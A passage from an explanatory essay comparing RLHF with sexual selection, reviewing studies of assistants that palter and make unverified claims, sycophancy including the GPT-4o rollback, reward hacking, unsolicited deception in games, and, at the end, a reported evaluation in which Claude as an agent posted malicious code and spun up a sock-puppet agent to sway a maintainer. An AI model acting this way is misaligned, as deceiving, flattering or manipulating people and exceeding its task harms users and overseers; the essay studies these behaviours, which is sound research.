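The belief measure is also rough. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, a model's probability for a one-word reply may not capture how uncertain the model is. Their figures for two OpenAI models also contain a mistake. For GPT-4o mini, they list a correlation of −0.48 beside an index of 0.952, but their own formula gives 0.52 for that correlation. The other entries have the same mismatch, so the printed correlations are probably ten times too large. This doesn't affect the results from the shop.

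Liang and colleagues also used a language model to count several kinds of misleading language. In the shop, RLHF increased the share of replies with unverified claims by about 56 percentage points and the share with paltering (true statements chosen to mislead) by about 58. On two other sets of questions, every kind they counted increased by only about 4 to 10 points. When people labeled the same kinds of language, they barely agreed with one another.

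After RLHF, paltering was associated with the largest loss to customers, nearly twice its loss before training, followed by unverified claims. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect. A customer can ignore an assistant that calls a vacuum cleaner wonderful, but may well buy the wrong one if the assistant doesn't mention that its filter type is unknown.

### Rating after the outcome

The shopping models came from an earlier experiment on a possible remedy, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated result of following the advice before judging it:

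1. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The rater sees this outcome as well as the conversation, and picks the better of two such episodes.
5. The developers train the assistant on these picks, as in ordinary RLHF.

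Llama-3.1-70B again played the customer and the rater, and also simulated the outcomes. The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Buying a more expensive suitable product scored less than 1.

With immediate ratings, the older model Llama-2-7b averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for benefit. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of these simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but benefit rose to 0.18.

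Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants talked to one version, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
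|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

This is close to the before-and-after test suggested by the spider example. A developer who collected only the first ratings would have seen almost no sign that one assistant was much worse, and would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with real benefit.

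The participants made imaginary purchases and learned the true outcome within minutes. The effects of poor legal or medical advice may take years to appear, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused them.

### When the simulation is wrong

The people in the study saw true outcomes, but training relied on simulated ones, which can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might expect, as long as the simulator has no access to what the assistant told the customer. An assistant can make a customer expect too much of a television, but its claims can't change which features the television has in the simulation. It therefore gains much less by exaggerating, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

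The argument works well for random mistakes. Suppose product A meets the customer's requirement and product B doesn't, and the rater gives 1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. If the simulator is right 80% of the time, a sale of A gets an average rating of 0.6 and a sale of B gets −0.6. Training still favours A, though less strongly than with perfect simulation.

But if the simulator is consistently wrong, always giving B the feature it lacks, a sale of B earns 1 and the assistant learns to recommend B. Hiding the conversation from the simulator doesn't help, because the mistake was there before the conversation began.

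The most worrying case may be an assistant that simulates the outcomes of its own advice. When Liang and colleagues had Llama-2-7b do this, the average benefit was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings. That is encouraging, but the test involved simulating whether a television has a certain feature, which is easy. If a model wrongly predicts that a remedy works, it may recommend the remedy and then simulate the patient's recovery, and training would reward the mistake.

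A simulation can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues give an upper limit on how much this can matter when later benefits count for less. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, at most γ^(N+1) of the possible difference in value lies beyond a simulation of N steps. With γ at 0.9, that is 31% after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. The limit assumes that the simulated steps are accurate.

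The evidence from the shop strongly supports the prediction that judging on appearance spreads misleading answers and judging on consequences curbs them. It is less clear how far this applies to the ratings companies collect, because language models did the judging during training. Raters also don't always need to see consequences. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model still judged each answer on the spot, but accuracy rose once it had the passage to check the answer against. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the judge learns enough about an answer's contents, by whatever means, before rewarding it.

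### Three meanings of "deceptive"

Researchers use "deceptive" for at least three things, which need different evidence:

- **A display that misleads.** An answer with an outdated figure can do this even if training never favoured the mistake.
- **A display selected because it misleads.** It earns more than it would if the chooser knew what it concealed.
- **A knowing misstatement.** The model represents the truth and states something else.

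A spider's worthless gift needs only selection, since it can spread whether or not the male has any idea that the parcel is empty.

Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval-like rewards can produce text that misleads people. Their programming experiment also shows selection, since a wrong program that passed the two easy tests received the same reward as a correct one. The case for selection is weaker for the passages, where the reward models may have favoured good arguments in general, and persuasive errors may have spread along with them.

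Wen and colleagues' results don't show that their model knowingly gave wrong answers. A model that has seen only a tenth of a passage often lacks the information to determine which answer is right. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on another model, whose developers had deliberately trained it to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen and colleagues studied. Perhaps that model wasn't knowingly giving wrong answers, or perhaps the detector was unsuited to finding this.

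The hindsight experiment is the best evidence of selection. Both assistants learned from simulated customers in the same shop, and the main difference was whether the rater saw the outcome. False claims that won approval under immediate ratings stopped winning it once the rater could see the outcome, so their success had depended on the outcome being hidden.

*Machine Bullshit* comes closest to showing that a model knowingly misstates facts. In 67.9% of the cases where the assistant's own table showed that a feature was absent, the trained model claimed it was present. But the evidence for what the model "believed" comes from its reply to a separate question, and a model might answer that question correctly without using the information when it writes to a customer.

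Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoid the question of intent by adapting a definition from research on animal behaviour. A model's message counts as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and if someone believing it would help the model achieve its instructed goal. They had 18 models choose a move in a simple game and then send the other player a message. Every model misreported its move in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when it could help them win. The true move was in the text available to them, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But the study didn't compare models before and after training on ratings, so it doesn't show whether raters' approval contributed to the misreporting.

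Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies describing models' misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. This applies most to claims that a model knows it is misleading people. A developer who wants to stop rewarding false claims about televisions doesn't need to establish whether the model knows they are false, because showing raters whether the television has the claimed feature removes much of the reward either way.

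## Flattery in GPT-4o

Someone a chatbot praises for quitting a job may never learn whether quitting was a good idea. Researchers call an answer sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update less than a week later because it flattered people too much.

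### What the update changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

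Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the thumbs score it 2 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, ideal training would cut the odds of a flattering answer to less than a fiftieth of their original value at the 80% weight and multiply them by about seven at 60%.

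Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard question sets and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. The expert testers, by contrast, were judging whether the model behaved as it should rather than whether they liked it.

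OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Complaints soon followed, some about more than tone. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

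OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These accounts are OpenAI's early assessment, and they include no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes. The thumbs reward plausibly contributed to the episode, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

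### Users who defended the flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the discussions studied. Some users felt that praise from ChatGPT meant nothing if it would validate any position, while others defended this validation as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. The protests show that some choosers will defend a display they have grown attached to. They are weaker evidence of a taste for flattery, because OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o months earlier. People may have missed the model's warmth, its writing style, or its familiarity.

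### Raters who prefer agreement

Researchers had found signs of the problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if they claimed to dislike it.

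To see whether raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to pick an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

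The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than either. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the agreeing answer scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

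People also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from failing to notice that a convincing argument supported a false claim. A user who has just stated the misconception has an extra reason to prefer a response that agrees.

Only two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers tracked increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so raters' approval can't be the only source of sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic model also learned to follow users' hints without a rater to approve its answers.

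### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training on a reward makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the starting model's answers agree with it while the rest correct it. If A is the average of the multiplier e^(reward/β) among agreeing answers, C its average among corrections and M its average among all answers, then under ideal training

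change in the share that agree = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / M.

This is the Price equation again, where an answer's relative success is its multiplier divided by M. Agreement increases exactly when A is greater than C.

When a model almost never agrees with a mistake, the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so the share of agreeing answers grows little. If agreeing answers have three times the average multiplier of corrections, a starting share of 50% rises to 75%, but a share of 1% rises only to about 3%.

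Comparing average rewards isn't always enough to predict the direction. In this invented example, half the starting answers agree, and each has a reward of 1. Nine-tenths of the corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining tenth, which are unusually good, have a reward of 3, so the average correction scores only 0.3.

| KL penalty (β) | A (agreeing answers) | C (corrections) | Share that agree after training |
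|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.2 | 15% |

When the penalty is strong, average rewards determine the result and agreement becomes more common, but when it is weak, the few excellent corrections come to dominate. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers score exceptionally well.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to raters. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correction, there is some chance P that a rater picks the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the formula that reward models use, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairings is positive.

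Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower reward on average. If they win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, they win 54% of comparisons overall. But their reward is on average about 0.09 lower than that of the answers they are compared with, because the formula assigns a large gap in reward to the lopsided defeats.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by using questions that included a user's wrong guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with small public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40% of them.

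The split predicted the effect of selection. When a reward model picked the best of several answers from a different language model, having more answers to choose from increased agreement with the user on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. However, the researchers had instructed the generating model to support the user in half the answers and to be accurate in the rest, so the reward models may have been responding partly to the encouraging tone of the supportive half.

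The paper also proposes a correction. Whenever A is greater than C, developers subtract

λ = β × ln(A/C)

from the reward of every answer that agrees with the mistake. In the example with β = 2, λ is about 0.4 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from increasing, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least.

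They did not test this penalty, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. It would also be hard to apply. Developers would need software that reliably recognises agreement, including agreement that only slants the facts, and a model trained against such software may learn to exploit its errors. They would also need to know which users are wrong, or they would penalise the model for agreeing with people who are right. The correction also only keeps sycophancy at its starting level.

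Shapira and colleagues' most relevant suggestion for GPT-4o is their conjecture that sycophancy will be greater when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the question. Hired raters often judge answers to other people's questions, but a thumbs-up in ChatGPT always comes from the person the answer agreed with or flattered. Developers could test the conjecture by having users and strangers rate the same answers.

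### Advice about quarrels

Questions about personal advice seldom have an agreed correct answer, so researchers compare chatbots' responses with people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 11,587 messages in which someone describes an action they have taken or might take. They counted how often 11 models endorsed the action, leaving out responses that took no clear position.

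| Messages | Number | How often models endorsed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for everyday advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people did (people: 39%) |
| Posts whose authors Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements about deception, self-harm and other harmful acts | 6,560 | 47% |

The study's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the three figures in the table. The figure needs some care because the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had condemned. The comparison with people giving everyday advice is more natural, and the gap there is just as large.

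Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where most Reddit readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how flattery changed the average answer on 7-point scales.

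| Rating | Imagined conflict, study 2a (804 people) | Imagined conflict, study 2b (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery made people less willing to apologise and more willing to come back. These effects were about equally strong whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether people thought a person or an AI had written it. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them.

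The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no group that got neutral advice or no advice. Criticism may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people more contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who got no advice, and their results are more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

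The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push those choices apart. A chatbot instructed to flatter much more did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

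Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed its slant. This could well be true of an investment decision but not of a quarrel, where the chatbot has heard only one side and the user's self-respect is involved. The two studies also measured different things, and a chatbot can change someone's mind less than a critic would and still help more than no advice.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three further experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on political topics such as gun control. Chatbots instructed to flatter made people's views more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused most of this change, while people enjoyed the chatbots mainly for their validation. Ratings of enjoyment could therefore reward validation without showing how the facts changed people's opinions.

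### A display made for each chooser

A widowbird shows the same tail to every female, but some animals adjust their courtship to their audience. In 2002, Gail Patricelli and colleagues used a robotic female to show that male satin bowerbirds vary the intensity of their display in response to a female's behaviour. A chatbot can also change the content of what it says, telling one user that a plan is bold and another that abandoning the same plan is wise.

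If half of raters support a policy and half oppose it, a model that always supports it pleases only half of them, and their preferences largely cancel out in training. Agreeing with whoever is asking pleases both groups, so a model can learn to agree as a general habit even when raters share no other preference. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about their measure of raters' bias, which can be positive for users on both sides of an issue.

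Tailoring also makes flattery hard to notice. Anyone can see that an answer is long or full of lists, but praise for a poem looks suspicious only when compared with what the model told someone who disliked the same poem, and users rarely see both answers. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people tended to regard flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

A display can also change what the chooser wants next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time they shared emotions. Participants chose immediately after sharing, so the preference may have been brief.

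*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of the chatbot. By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

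These changes concern people's taste for chatbots over friends. A runaway process would require a growing taste for flattery itself, and the evidence is against this. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to prefer a certain amount of flattery, like a female widowbird that prefers a particular length of tail, and current chatbots may already be close to that amount.

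### Do users become resistant?

If flattery harms people, we might expect them to learn to discount it, much as chase-away selection would make females harder to impress. The closest thing to a long-term test of this looked at warmth rather than flattery. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted like an eager friend. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

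At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. After 20 conversations the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. Moderately warm versions were the most popular throughout. A developer who relied on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run.

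People grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Each week they felt sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. The flattery trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found even less sign of resistance, since users of the flattering version felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

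Warning people about flattery doesn't seem to protect them either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot a little less, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, and were less inclined to use it again. But the banner had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

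*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows exactly how a chatbot chooses what to say. This knowledge makes the user less likely to spiral into a false belief but does not remove the danger. The user can't ignore the chatbot, because a flattering chatbot can still pass on real evidence.

Experience may help more than warnings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot moved people further from their initial leanings if they used AI at least weekly. These users may have learned to look past the flattery, or people who are good at looking past it may use AI more.

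The two kinds of resistance affect training differently. Users who like flattery less will reward it less, even if it still sways them, while users who aren't fooled by flattery but still enjoy it will keep giving it a thumbs-up.

### Flattery in newer models

Researchers define sycophancy in several ways, from accepting a false claim to endorsing a selfish act, so no single score ranks all models. Conlon and Schwardmann made one of the broadest comparisons by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were not clearly better or worse. The comparison dates from May 2026 and doesn't cover later models.

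Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The two surveys' results differ, perhaps because a model can become friendlier without becoming more one-sided.

Several methods reduce flattery in experiments. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic answers by adding a request for truthfulness before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. In the three-week trial, the researchers made their neutral chatbot by running each draft through the model again to remove validating language. OpenAI's two accounts include no scores from before and after its changes, so readers can't tell from them which remedies worked.

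Such methods may make a developer's chatbot less popular. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best.

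## Where the comparison between mates and raters holds and where it fails

A user who rewards a flattering chatbot may suffer for it later, much as a female spider that accepts an empty gift may lay fewer eggs. But a hired rater loses nothing by picking a flattering answer to someone else's question. Such differences matter only if they change what we should expect trained models to write, and several of them do.

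### Who pays for a bad choice

A peahen may never find out that she picked an unhealthy mate, but if her chicks die, the genes behind her taste become rarer. Selection can therefore correct a harmful taste without any female learning anything. Females could rarely learn from their choices anyway, because the young take a long time to grow up and many invertebrates die before seeing theirs.

Raters who choose badly don't automatically become rarer in the same way. A company can weed them out only if it checks their ratings against a more reliable standard. We should therefore expect harmful tastes to last longer among raters than among mates, particularly where nobody checks the answers.

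Users are somewhere between mates and raters. Someone who buys the wrong television on a chatbot's advice bears the loss and may stop using the chatbot, but the developer can't tell from this which answer was at fault. Other people may bear part of the loss too. If a chatbot's flattery makes a user less willing to apologise to a friend, the friend has no way to rate the answer.

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, posted on Marginal Revolution in March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that a model "reproduces" when customers like it enough to buy the next version, which favours usefulness but also sycophancy. Mates can favour worse traits. A woman who prefers unfaithful men may be worse off, but if her sons are unfaithful too, they may give her many grandchildren, and her preference can persist. Cowen sees nothing comparable among consumers and calls the selection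 pressures on AI relatively benign. The main exception is military buyers, who may want models that help kill people and follow orders, though Cowen thinks the real risk there comes from the people giving the orders.

Cowen is right that customers get no hidden benefit of this kind from choosing a flatterer. But a harmful taste needs a hidden benefit to persist only if selection works against it, and customers who like flattery don't die out. Cowen also assumes that happy customers are well served, but in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people rated two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

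### Choosers that developers can change

Raters don't inherit their tastes along with the text they judge, so when a habit becomes more common in the text, we have no reason to assume that the taste for it is growing too. The closest thing to such inheritance is a reward model that a company builds from its latest language model.

The comparison also fails because developers can change how a model's answers are judged, while nobody can change how a peahen chooses a mate. Developers can replace a reward model, show raters the outcome of an answer, or use a test instead of a rater. A useless ornament may take many generations to disappear, but a useless verbal habit could be gone in the next version of a model if its developers find the cause in time.

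Developers can correct only what they notice, and they are also choosers. A company that compares two reward designs by asking which resulting model users prefer is still selecting by users' taste. OpenAI did something close to this when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o because users in a trial had liked it.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, expects better choosers to help only for a while. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) should help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost everything. To fix a grader, developers have to find answers that it wrongly approves, and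 this gets harder as the answers become harder for people to judge.

### The KL penalty is not a predator

Predators and the KL penalty can both stop a display from growing, but for different reasons. Predators limit the length of a bird's tail only to the extent that a longer tail makes the bird less likely to survive. The KL penalty depends on how far the model has moved from its starting probabilities, whether or not the change does harm.

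Suppose training raises the share of flattering answers by 25 percentage points and leaves the model otherwise unchanged. If the share starts at 1%, the KL distance from the original model is about 0.63. If it starts at 50%, the distance is about 0.13, so the KL penalty for the same increase is about a fifth as large. We should therefore expect training to exaggerate common habits more readily than rare ones that raters like equally well, even if the common habits do more harm.

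The KL penalty doesn't make displays honest either. A large ornament can be an honest sign of strength if growing it would harm a weak male more than a strong one. But the KL penalty is no larger for a confident wrong answer than for a confident right answer that the starting model was equally likely to give.

### Copying and gradient steps

Animal populations change because some individuals leave more copies of their genes than others. Language models change by gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the parameters that make highly rewarded answers more likely. Some critics think such differences make evolution a useless guide to AI.

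*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the best case for rejecting an evolutionary comparison when AI development lacks the mechanism behind it. Pope argues against the claim that AI abilities will jump suddenly because human abilities did. By his conservative estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Human abilities took off once culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI developers don't train a model from scratch for billions of steps, delete it, and keep only one small change to how the next model learns, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump. He concludes more generally that if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary event, and AI development lacks that mechanism,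 we shouldn't cite the event even as an illustration.

This rule is sound, and it rules out applying Fisher's genetic link to text. But we have to apply it one mechanism at a time, and selection among displays does happen in training. Biologists describe copying with the replicator equation. For answers instead of animals, it is

rate of change of an answer's share = share × (its reward − average reward).

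If the rewards stay fixed, selection over a time t multiplies each share by e^(reward × t) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Ideal training with a KL penalty does the same with e^(reward/β). The results are identical when t = 1/β, so halving β has the same effect as letting selection run for twice as long.

Real training departs from this ideal because a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the chances of answers nobody scored. This probably happened when goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Genes that affect several traits have similar side effects, as in Roff's crickets. We can expect side effects in both cases, but we can't predict which ones from the theory of selection.

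Soubki and colleagues point out a further complication for traits inside the model, which is that the same answer may produce a different pattern of internal activity after the model changes. The transmission term in the Price equation, which is zero for traits of the text, therefore need not be zero for these internal traits. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiment by training only the layers above the one they measured. Ordinary training isn't restricted in this way, so changes in a model's text are easier to account for than changes in the internal processes that produce it.

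### Dogs and brains

Some people prefer to compare training with selective breeding, because developers choose both the tasks and the rewards. Selective breeding turned wolves into dogs, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders can also favour traits that would never have succeeded in the wild, so perhaps developers can reward better conduct than people usually manage. Gradient steps may even shape behaviour more precisely than breeding does, since they don't depend on useful mutations.

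Breeding describes the developer's role better than mate choice does. But breeders also choose by what they can observe, so they can still misjudge qualities they can't see. People who bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces got many dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer who wants to reward good conduct still has to distinguish it from a good imitation.

A more pessimistic comparison is with how evolution aligned animals' brains with their genes. Genes can't direct an animal from moment to moment, so they build a brain with drives such as hunger, fear and sexual attraction, and the brain learns from what satisfies them. Animals whose drives rewarded the wrong things tended to die without young. The species alive today are therefore the survivors of an enormous number of failures, and we couldn't safely allow nearly as many with powerful AI. Animals also evolved many separate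 drives instead of one general urge to maximise their offspring, which suggests developers shouldn't rely on a single measure of success.

The number of failures is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because evolution works by trial and error even on problems an engineer would find easy. The point about separate drives is more useful, because a reward model gives each answer a single number, so a pleasant tone can make up for a factual mistake. Separate scores, with a minimum for accuracy, would prevent that if developers could measure accuracy.

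### Mattsson's biased judge

*An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) treats RLHF as a game between two populations of models and applies the replicator equation to it. Each model is either aligned, meaning it follows the intentions of the prompt and human values, or misaligned. A judge compares one model from each population, and we can read each payoff as a model's chance of winning. The first payoff in each cell of the table belongs to model 1.

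| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | a, b | 1 − ε, ε |
| Model 1 misaligned | ε, 1 − ε | c, d |

ε is the chance that the judge mistakenly picks a misaligned answer over an aligned one. When both models are aligned or both are misaligned, the judge chooses by something else, such as brevity or an authoritative voice, and the two models' payoffs add up to 1. If the judge is neutral, a, b, c and d are all about 0.5. An aligned model then does better whatever its opponent does, so both populations become aligned.

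Mattsson's biased judge favours model 2 so strongly that a and c are both smaller than ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a and c are both 0.05. If both models are aligned, model 1 wins 5% of the time. If only model 1 becomes misaligned, it wins 10% of the time because of the judge's mistakes. Mattsson concludes that the populations settle with model 1 misaligned and model 2 aligned, so a biased judge trains for misalignment.

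The payoffs don't quite give that result. Once model 1 is misaligned, model 2 wins 90% of the time if aligned and 95% if misaligned. When model 2 then becomes misaligned, model 1 does better by being aligned again, so the populations cycle without settling. Averaged over time, about 6% of population 1 and 94% of population 2 are aligned, which is close to what Mattsson describes. The stated result would hold exactly if the judge favoured model 2 only when both models were aligned.

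The misaligned population is also, oddly, the one the judge dislikes. In ordinary RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model, and training favours the winner. In a more relevant case covered by the same payoffs, the judge prefers the misaligned answer more than half the time and is otherwise neutral. Being misaligned then always does better, and both populations become misaligned. We would expect this when wrong answers are more convincing than right ones.

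The model has no KL penalty, and the judge never learns anything new about an answer's hidden quality. Mattsson presents the model as a first analysis and suggests that later versions limit the number of rounds and the size of the populations.

### Models that take account of the grader

A male widowbird's tail can attract females even if he knows nothing about their tastes. But a language model has learned from a great deal of text about how people judge work, and it may adjust its answers to suit whoever is rating them.

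*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid because training rewards a high score rather than real help. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude, working as an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself), posted malicious code on a public website. It then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable.

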